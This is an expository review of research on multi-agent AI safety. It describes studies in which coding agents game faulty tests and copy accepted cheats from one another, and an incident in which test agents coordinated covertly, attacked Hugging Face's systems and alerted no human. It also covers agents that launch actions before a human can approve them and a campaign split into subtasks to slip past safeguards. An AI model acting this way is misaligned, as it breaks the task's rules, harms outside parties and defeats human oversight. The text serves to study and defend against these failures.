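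Teams often save money by checking only the cases on which agents disagree, but this can also fail when the agents share a mistake. Krishnamaneni (2026) calculated the results for nine voters who are normally wrong 20 per cent of the time in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. In one case in ten, the voters all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong far more often. A checker that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can examine only some of the votes.

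| Voters' error rate when the evidence is bad | Wrong verdicts, checking close votes | Wrong verdicts, checking the same number at random |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% |

The figures match a rule of checking every vote that splits 5–4 or 6–3. At an error rate of 80 per cent, about 26 per cent of the votes based on bad evidence are that close. At 90 per cent, only about 5 per cent are, because nearly all the voters agree on the wrong answer. At that rate, near-unanimous votes need checking too. Choosing which cases to check by the expected reduction in errors cut wrong verdicts to 6.73 per cent, but this requires an estimate of how often the voters share bad evidence.

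Models can't reliably tell which mistakes a check can catch. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested this on the rules of a deployed credit agent, and every model tended to claim that a checker could settle questions that needed judgement. The evidence comes from only 24 such rules, so the size of this tendency is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check a long task. If each step is right with probability *p*, and the chance of reaching the next check without a mistake must be at least *τ*, checks can be at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps apart, rounded down. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the limit is 13 steps. A 100-step task then needs eight checks, and if each check repairs a mistake 99 per cent of the time, the chance that any check fails to repair one is at most 3.8 per cent. Without checks, the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly could be as low as 0.6 per cent.

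In the same model, a single check at the end would fail only about 1 per cent of the time, because it can fail only once. This assumes that a mistake is as easy to repair after 100 steps as after 13. Early checks are useful when fixing a mistake late would mean redoing work, or when an agent might do something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

Designers also have to decide which agent needs help. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) insert a false statement into a team's work and compare the result with a run without it. For each agent, they measure how much the statement changes what the agent receives and how much that changes what it passes on. With one kind of error, these measurements combine into a single gain, like that of a car in a line. With several kinds, they use tables of numbers instead, because one kind of error can cause another.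 For example, an invented fact can lead the next agent to write something irrelevant as well as something false.

Yu and colleagues combined these measurements along the paths between agents to predict how strongly whole teams would respond to an error. They tested six team structures running on three Qwen models. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical prediction that did not use the chain of responses. They predicted how much the final text would change, not how often the team would fail. They also used measurements of each agent's performance to choose which one should receive extra documents. Teams given the documents were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than teams without them, and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving the documents to any agent would probably have produced some of that gain.

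## Cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another

The agents in the last section mostly believed the mistakes they passed on. Agents can also learn from one another to break a rule they have read and understood. Researchers have studied this mainly through *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Suppose a problem asks for a program that adds two numbers, and one of the tests wrongly expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program returns 5 and fails that test. A program can pass every test if it has a special rule that returns 6, the wrong answer, whenever the inputs are 2 and 3.

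Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems like this to find out whether agents copy such cheats. Each problem had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report that the test was faulty.

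Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most versions, a program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because of the faulty test, the program always labelled correct code "rejected" and labelled successful cheats "accepted".

### From single agents to teams

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In the first round, 33 per cent of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated, although the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid found that the rise was explained by a single sentence in the instructions, which told teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. Working in a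 group therefore had little to do with the first cheats.

Agents began copying one another once the record had entries. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of copying, because teams in which no agent cheated in the first round may have had problems on which few agents would ever cheat.

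Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by setting how many accepted cheats each agent would see. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, for each of three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough for most of the increase. The 44 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna equals the rate among single agents who had read the sentence about acceptance, so this model was already prone to cheat before it saw a teammate do so. About 80 per cent of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's 17 experiments ran on it. (That total counts an agent again in each round.)

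### Permission or a working method

After one agent's cheat is accepted, other agents could be influenced because they infer that the system tolerates cheating, or because they see code that passes. Vaid found evidence for both explanations.

To test the first, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record listed it as accepted, 96 per cent copied it. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent copied it. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning as a reason to copy the cheat. Such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice, so the experiment with labels is stronger evidence.

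But 68 per cent is still far above the 7 per cent of agents that cheated alone, so a cheat can spread without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated.

Whether agents copied a cheat did not depend much on who they were told had written it. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when Vaid presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. The way the cheat was written mattered more, as agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

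### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code, leaving 191 agents free to choose. On the first problem, the share of these agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

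The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the agents who were free to choose, yet 11 per cent cheated in the first round after its cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, while none of the 155 agents in teams of seven with an empty record did. So cheating in the networks probably began in many places, as agents saw correct code fail, and spread from there.

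Cheating spread on the first problem but not on the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through a large network therefore comes from a single programming problem. Vaid's totals imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second.

### Warnings and new tasks

Honest agents planted in the networks slowed the spread when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings. Warnings had a larger effect in an experiment where the record showed the work of six teammates, one of them a cheater. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

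Warnings worked much less well when the record listed the cheat as "accepted". Of the agents that were warned, 82 per cent still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference. Vaid suggests withholding the "accepted" label until code has also passed hidden tests.

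Cheating could carry over to a new task. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and honest work could not pass the tests in any of them. The experiments measure how readily agents copy a cheat under those conditions. How often a first cheat appears in ordinary use remains unknown.

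### Models that copy and models that do not

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a similar split between models. Agents were paired at random with a peer that cheated, was honest or sent no message. Two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90 per cent of their agents read the cheating peer's message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated nearly every time, whatever the peer did. DeepSeek was the most easily swayed, cheating 78.3 per cent of the time with a silent peer, 98.3 per cent with a cheating one and 45 per cent with an honest one. Averaging over models can hide large effects on a few of them. Across all the models, a cheating peer raised the average rate only from 62.9 to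 66.2 per cent, and an honest one lowered it to 55.7 per cent.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until the models cheated on programming tasks, then showed the resulting code to agents running on other models. They counted a new program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed checker and failed a strict one. The table shows how often agents cheated after seeing ten programs from a cheating agent, called the source. One source mostly hid its trick in a configuration file, and the other mostly ended the test run early.

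| Model | Configuration file | Early ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looked like ordinary testing equipment, which an agent might reuse without much thought. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they tested different versions of Claude and GPT. Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7. The tasks also differed, in that Hu and colleagues' agents could pass by solving the problem.

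GPT-5.5's cheating rate was low on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it saw the error report, it went on to cheat in about 25 per cent of cases with the configuration-file source. A test that recorded only the first attempt would have missed the later cheating.

Standard benchmarks may not show how a model responds to its peers. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation covered certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, and existing alignment benchmarks did not predict a model's compliance. Several pressures caused large drops in compliance, including telling an agent that a peer had been fined or had escaped an audit.

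### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will become more common as agents build on one another's code. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed the checker, and a small share *x* of all such programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about *kx*. Let *θ* be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one, and *u* the probability that it passes the checker when it has seen none. About *kxθ* of the new programs are cheats, compared with about *u* that pass without having copied one. The share of cheats among passing programs is therefore multiplied at each step by:

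*R* = *kθ* / *u*

*R* is a gain, like that of a car in a line. Suppose each agent sees five programs and cheats 6 per cent of the time after seeing one cheat. If agents can pass 80 per cent of tasks without cheating, *R* is 0.375 and the cheat dies out. If the tasks are so hard that agents can pass only 20 per cent, *R* is 1.5 and the cheat spreads. The agents are no more willing to copy a cheat when tasks are hard, but they see cheats more often because there are fewer good programs to dilute them.

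Experiments with chains of agents agreed with this. The original cheating agent took part only in the first step, and later agents saw only the work of the agent before them. On the full set of tasks, correct programs generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that a model solved correctly no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew, and the comments agents wrote to justify the cheat became more common and more persuasive. The formula covers only the early stage, when cheats are rare, and assumes that agents draw their examples at random.

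Agents in a team can also filter out a cheat. When one agent combined the work of four others into a final program, almost no cheats survived if at least one agent that hadn't cheated had also passed the checker. Cheats survived much more often when only the cheating agent had passed.

Ideas that do not help an agent with its task seem easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one of six coding agents an ideology and instructions to spread it. They had refined the instructions over many generations to make them more infectious. Calls for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless causes, such as protecting whales, spread more widely. Adding a brief warning to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. The researchers call the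 risk "real but currently limited".

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents playing games with one another drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing the model's existing traits worked better.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood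 Research, spent six days at OpenAI, using AI to help them read the agents' messages and reasoning.

Many of the agents could not solve their tasks as instructed and hoped to learn how to trick the program that scored the test. They often recognised that attacking another company was not part of their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting each other's goals as one of four patterns of misbehaviour behind the attack. The other three were reward hacking, unauthorised communication and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. In one case, an agent held back because it thought the next step would harm an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on.

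Agents also sometimes restrained one another. One asked the group whether it could email a real person to request access to data, another objected, and the first dropped the plan. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

The share of agents active on the message board that joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. That resembles the jump in Vaid's teams after a cheat succeeded. But nobody ran the same agents without the messages, so it is unclear how many would have attacked on their own.

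Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, thinks the group made its members' behaviour worse, but cautions that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may only have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. None of them reported the attack, perhaps because an agent inclined to report it would probably never have found the board.

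The agents' stated motives are inconclusive. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully, and they warn that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents involved.

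Commentators also disagree about whether to blame the agents or the people running them. A writer for the security news site WeLiveSecurity called the incident "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". OpenAI acknowledges that it had not applied many of its usual safeguards to the test. It later found that agents could be made more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test by adding the instructions and software used with its public ChatGPT models. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how far such behaviour would spread among agents under normal supervision.

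## What tests of single agents could and could not have caught

Small errors grew in a different way in each of the eight cases, so a tester would have needed a different measurement to predict each problem.

| Case | Small error or leaning | How it grew | System-level effect | What a test would have had to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods and crowds | A mild preference, or one person's slightly higher threshold | Each move or new rioter changed other people's choices | A segregated city; a riot that stops at one person | Everyone's preferences or thresholds, where everyone starts, and who influences whom |
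| Cruise control | A follower slows slightly more than its leader | Each car enlarged the slowdown | A traffic jam | The gain at every frequency |
| Pricing programs | A fixed markup, or quick matching of price cuts | Each program reacted to the other's reactions | Prices far above the competitive level | Each program's response to a rival that also responds |
| Shared screening model | Wrong rejection of 10 per cent of good applicants | Every employer repeated the same mistakes | The same people rejected everywhere | The correlation between employers' errors |
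| Credit teams | A gap of a few points between men and women | Agents moved towards opinions they had read | A larger gap than any member's in a few teams, a smaller one in more | How an agent's verdict changes after it reads others' reasons |
| Shared conventions | No clear preference at first, a slight one by the third encounter | Agents repeated words that had matched | A whole population using one word | Choices after every possible memory, and the size of the group |
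| Teams doing a task | One misread figure | Later agents built on it without checking it | A wrong report that passes review | How often each agent catches a mistake in what it receives |
| Cheating | A few agents that cheat | Agents copied code that had passed | Cheating by most of a team | The rate of cheating after seeing a cheat, and how often agents see one |

An ordinary audit of each agent on its own could have caught some of these problems, such as the booksellers' missing price limits and the screening models' bias against older applicants.

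In other cases, such as Schelling's residents and the pricing agents told to maximise profit, even a more thorough test against the same preferences or instructions would have found nothing to correct.

### Default behaviour and the response function

Several audits would have failed because they measured how agents behave by default, when the group's behaviour depended on how agents respond to one another. For example, Vaid's single agents rarely cheated, but that low rate did not indicate how readily they would copy a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

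A larger test of a single agent can close this gap, and in three of the cases it did, by giving the agent the kind of input that other agents would have produced. Traffic engineers predicted how a line of cars would behave from one car's response to the car ahead. Flint and colleagues predicted how populations would behave from one model's responses to every possible memory. Vaid found that an agent would copy a cheat from a made-up record of its teammates' work.

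Such inputs have to be realistic. Vaid's agents seldom copied cheats that the experimenters had written, so a tester who wrote all the examples by hand would have greatly underestimated the danger.

To predict a group's behaviour from one agent's responses, the tester also has to know which inputs each agent will receive. The traffic engineers knew that each car follows the one ahead, and Flint and colleagues chose partners at random. The same readiness to copy can make a cheat die out or spread through the group, depending on how much honest code the agents also see.

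### Quantities that belong to no single agent

Correlation involves at least two agents, so an audit of one employer's screening program cannot reveal it. An auditor who could run every employer's program on the same CVs and record each program's individual answers could easily calculate the correlation. But an employer usually knows only its own program, just as a German petrol station could not look up which of its competitors had bought pricing software.

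Testing a single agent also leaves out group size, the shape of the network and the starting position. One of the Llama agents' preferences reversed only in larger groups. In Granovetter's riot model, adding friendships usually kept the riot from spreading beyond one person. Schelling's model city would have stayed mixed if its residents had started in a chessboard pattern.

### Leanings too small to detect

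Sometimes a test measures the right quantity but has too few trials. Suppose an agent chooses the northern hospital site 51 per cent of the time, and a tester wants to distinguish it from an agent with no preference. A common standard is a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent *power*, the probability of detecting a real preference.

To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the tester must disregard any result within 1.96 standard errors of 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting past that mark, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The one-point lean therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors. For a share near one half, the standard error is 0.5/√*n*, so the number of trials is:

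*n* = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 19,600

Detecting a five-point lean would take only about 780 trials, but detecting a lean of a tenth of a point would take nearly two million. With 400 trials, the tester would flag the 51 per cent agent about 7 per cent of the time, hardly more often than an unbiased agent.

A large group can act on a lean more reliably than a test of the same size can detect it. A majority of 10,001 independent agents with this lean would choose the northern site about 98 per cent of the time. A tester who ran one agent 10,001 times would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. The rates differ because a bare majority is enough to decide the vote but too small to count as significant in the test.

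Testing how an agent responds to particular histories can take far fewer trials than repeating the same question, if the tester knows which histories to compare. Llama 3.1's first choices leaned towards M by 0.8 points, and confirming that lean would take about 30,000 trials. But after one pair of mirror-image histories, its rates of choosing the corresponding letter differed by about 40 points, and about 22 trials of each history would usually reveal the difference. A tester who didn't know which pair to check would have to compare all 682. With that many comparisons, each history would need about 65 trials, or nearly 90,000 in all.

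### Accidents in which no part fails

Safety engineers learned the limits of testing parts separately long before language models existed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England where every component worked as specified. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave its controls unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant.

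One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. Catalyst had already gone into the reactor, but the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, as another example. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal for that equipment. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early.

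More reliable parts would not have prevented either accident. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part meets its specification under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. Backup parts can also add new problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem it found came from the program that managed the duplication.

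Leveson concludes that nobody can assess the safety of a component in isolation. This is true of a test against the component's own specification. But an engineer who fed the landing software a recording of the leg sensors during unfolding would probably have seen it shut down the engines. Like the two-car tests, this would have tested one component with realistic input from another.

### Two proofs that safe agents can form an unsafe group

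*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proved that two agents can do something forbidden together even if neither can do it alone. For example, suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files and another can send email to outsiders. Leaking a file by email takes both abilities, so the agents can only do it together.

The proof starts with a list of capabilities and a list of rules about which capabilities together make another one possible. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything that the set leads to when the rules are applied until they add nothing new. The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*:

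- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The failure can happen only if some rule needs more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, anything the pair could reach would be within reach of at least one member alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The rules seem to be common. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent had a step that needed several capabilities at once, although this does not show that any of the combinations was harmful. Anderson describes a harmful combination, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave them to other copies of Claude. Safeguards that checked each subtask separately did not detect the campaign.

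The theorem covers less than its title suggests. It assumes that an agent either has a capability or lacks it, that agents pool all their capabilities, and that the list of rules is complete. It does not address whether agents would choose to use what they pool. Given a complete list of rules, a program can quickly compute what the agents can reach together. The theorem therefore rules out approving a group because each member passed alone, but it does not rule out predicting the group's abilities from accurate descriptions of its members.

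*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies whether agents choose to stay *corrigible*, meaning that they let people approve or stop their actions. In the single-agent version of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Waiting is useful to an agent that is unsure whether its action would do good, because the person will usually stop a harmful one.

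Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues show that it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when:

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

A larger *β* means the person chooses more randomly. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, agent 1's gets 40 per cent of the budget and agent 2's gets 60 per cent. The table shows the profit that agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order.

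| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent prefers to wait if the other scraps its campaign, so both pass an individual test. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects to do better by launching too. If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 is in the same position. Both launching without asking is the only outcome in which neither agent would want to change its own choice.

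Both agents barely pass the individual test, by 0.49 to 0.48, but the result does not depend on the margin being this small. Under the paper's formula, launching together is stable whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other agent's to lose the same amount.

The result depends on how the two actions combine. If their joint value is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait together, whatever their beliefs and however many there are. Agrawal and colleagues call this exception "knife-edge" because even a fixed bonus for acting together can stop agents from waiting. But the bonus affects only agents near the threshold. If the other agent acts, a bonus of 0.15 stops an agent with *μ* = 0.4 from waiting, but one with *μ* = 0.3 still waits.

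The breakdown also requires a manager who makes mistakes, since neither agent could gain by pre-empting a manager who always chose correctly. The analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs when they disagree. Agrawal and colleagues expect that relaxing these assumptions could make the problem better or worse.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems, each of which waits for approval if the other is switched off. When both are running, each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and in either case neither would gain by changing its choice alone. What happens depends on what each system expects the other to do, so testing one system by itself would not settle it.

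### How engineers combine guarantees

Both proofs show that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, but not that every such group is. Engineers routinely build complex machines from parts that different companies have tested separately. One method that makes this possible is the *assume-guarantee contract*, which states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it will do if those needs are met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies valid information about refund limits, and guarantees that the agent stays within those limits.

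Formally, if *A* is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and *G* the set in which the guarantee holds, a component satisfies the contract when all its possible behaviours lie in:

*G* ∪ *not-A*

Under a contract, a component must keep its guarantee as long as its assumption holds. When one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, an engineer can connect the two without testing every combination of their behaviours. A contract for the English reactor would have had to state when it was safe to freeze the controls, and someone might then have noticed that the cooling water had to be flowing fast enough first.

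Limits on gain work the same way. If every car's gain is at most one at every frequency, no oscillation grows along a line of cars, whatever the line's length or mix of models. A regulator could therefore certify each car separately, without knowing which others it would meet. The same approach can cover a whole network. If no agent's output ever changes by more than 0.9 times the largest change in its inputs, a single disturbance dies out whatever the network's shape or size. A steady push on every agent can build up, but to no more than ten times the size of the push.

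When two agents' promises depend on each other, the reasoning is valid, though it looks circular, if both agents start out keeping their promises and each keeps its own for one step longer than the other has. For example, two pricing programs could each promise not to charge more than 100 dollars unless the other already has. If both start below 100 dollars, neither can be the first to exceed the limit.

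Safety margins help with problems nobody has foreseen. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. They reject the view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, because designers can often simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. They also warn that added safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

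Contracts are less useful against correlated errors. An engineer who does not know how the parts' failures are related can only add up their failure rates to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one part fails. For a hundred parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time, that limit is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Limits on gain do not help when many employers use one flawed screening program, because the employers do not pass errors to one another.

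### Contracts for learned agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that contracts can work for language-model agents if they guarantee probabilities instead of certainties. They describe a robot that visits patients in their rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the house rules, another checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next one's assumption. If each layer works 99 per cent of the time when the previous ones have worked, the whole system works about 97 per cent of the time (0.99³).

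The proposed architecture covers one agent. Bensalem and colleagues list extending it to several agents as an open problem, along with handling conditions that change after testing and estimating probabilities from runs that are not independent.

A contract for a learned agent is easiest to trust when a simple program outside the model enforces it. A price cap or refund limit holds whatever the model decides, as long as the model cannot bypass the program. Broader guarantees are harder to enforce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. In one of them, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Limiting single actions did not make the whole plan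 safe, even for one agent.

Writing the contract can also be hard. On one benchmark cited in a review by Dantas and colleagues, language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25 to 34 per cent of the time. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

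Where a promise depends on the model, testers can only estimate how often it will hold. An agent that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure probably fails less than once in a thousand times, but only on inputs like those in the tests, and other agents can change the inputs it receives. A contract promising that Vaid's agents rarely cheat would have to list "no accepted cheats in the record" as an assumption, and something else in the system would have to guarantee that the assumption holds.

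Limits on gain are also harder to apply to agents that exchange text. Engineers can measure a slowdown in metres per second, but they have no standard unit for the size of a disturbance in a paragraph. Changing one word, such as "rejected" to "accepted", can alter what an agent does next. Testers can still measure gain for a narrow quantity, such as a price or the probability of choosing one of two words.

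A measured response function also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Claude Opus 5 copied cheats far less often than Opus 4.7 did, so a contract based on tests of one version would have been wrong for the other.

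## How whole systems are tested and supervised

When testers cannot predict a group's behaviour from measurements of individual agents, they have to run the agents together. They can do this in a simulation before release, or in real use with some way of stopping them.

### Simulated populations

Simulating a population at several sizes can reveal changes like the one in the Llama agents, whose preference reversed in groups of six or more. These simulations take a lot of computation, because the agents in a group influence one another and so each run gives only one independent result. If a thousand agents all settle on the same word, the tester has one observation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a group fails less than once in a hundred runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. If each run has 1,000 agents that make 50 choices each, testing one group size takes 15 million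 calls to the model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Gradient Institute's August 2026 framework for the Australian government, adds that agents adapt to one another and that the same starting point can lead to different results. Researchers therefore simplify their simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what they test and what happens in use. An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommends combining simulations with records from real use, comparisons with a baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Open-source software for such experiments includes the toolkit described in *RISKLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

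Testers can learn more from a simulation by disturbing it. The August framework suggests disabling one agent, corrupting a message or delaying a reply, then measuring whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. This is close to measuring the whole system's gain, or how much it amplifies an error.

### Limits on the whole workflow

Some rules apply to the combined actions of several agents. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a company that allows purchases of up to $100 without approval and spending of up to $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 are each allowed but together break the daily limit. To catch this, a monitor has to identify which purchases count towards the same limit and keep a running total of them.

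*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each make a valid payment of 6 and together spend 12. Checking the total in a central ledger before each payment would prevent this. A fixed quota for each agent would also prevent it, but an agent that needed more could not use what another had left over.

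Checking a plan in simulation before carrying it out also helps, if the planner leaves a margin. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), running a workflow's parts one after another broke a shared limit for 51 per cent of requests. When a program instead released the plan that did best in its own simulations, one release in five still failed a separate check. Most of the plans that failed had only just met the limit in the first simulations, by luck. The failure rate was 81 per cent for plans that seemed to be within 0.5 per cent of the limit, 21 per cent for those between 0.5 and 2 per cent below it, and zero for those further below, so a margin of 2 per cent would have excluded every failure.

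### Service agents that overspend together

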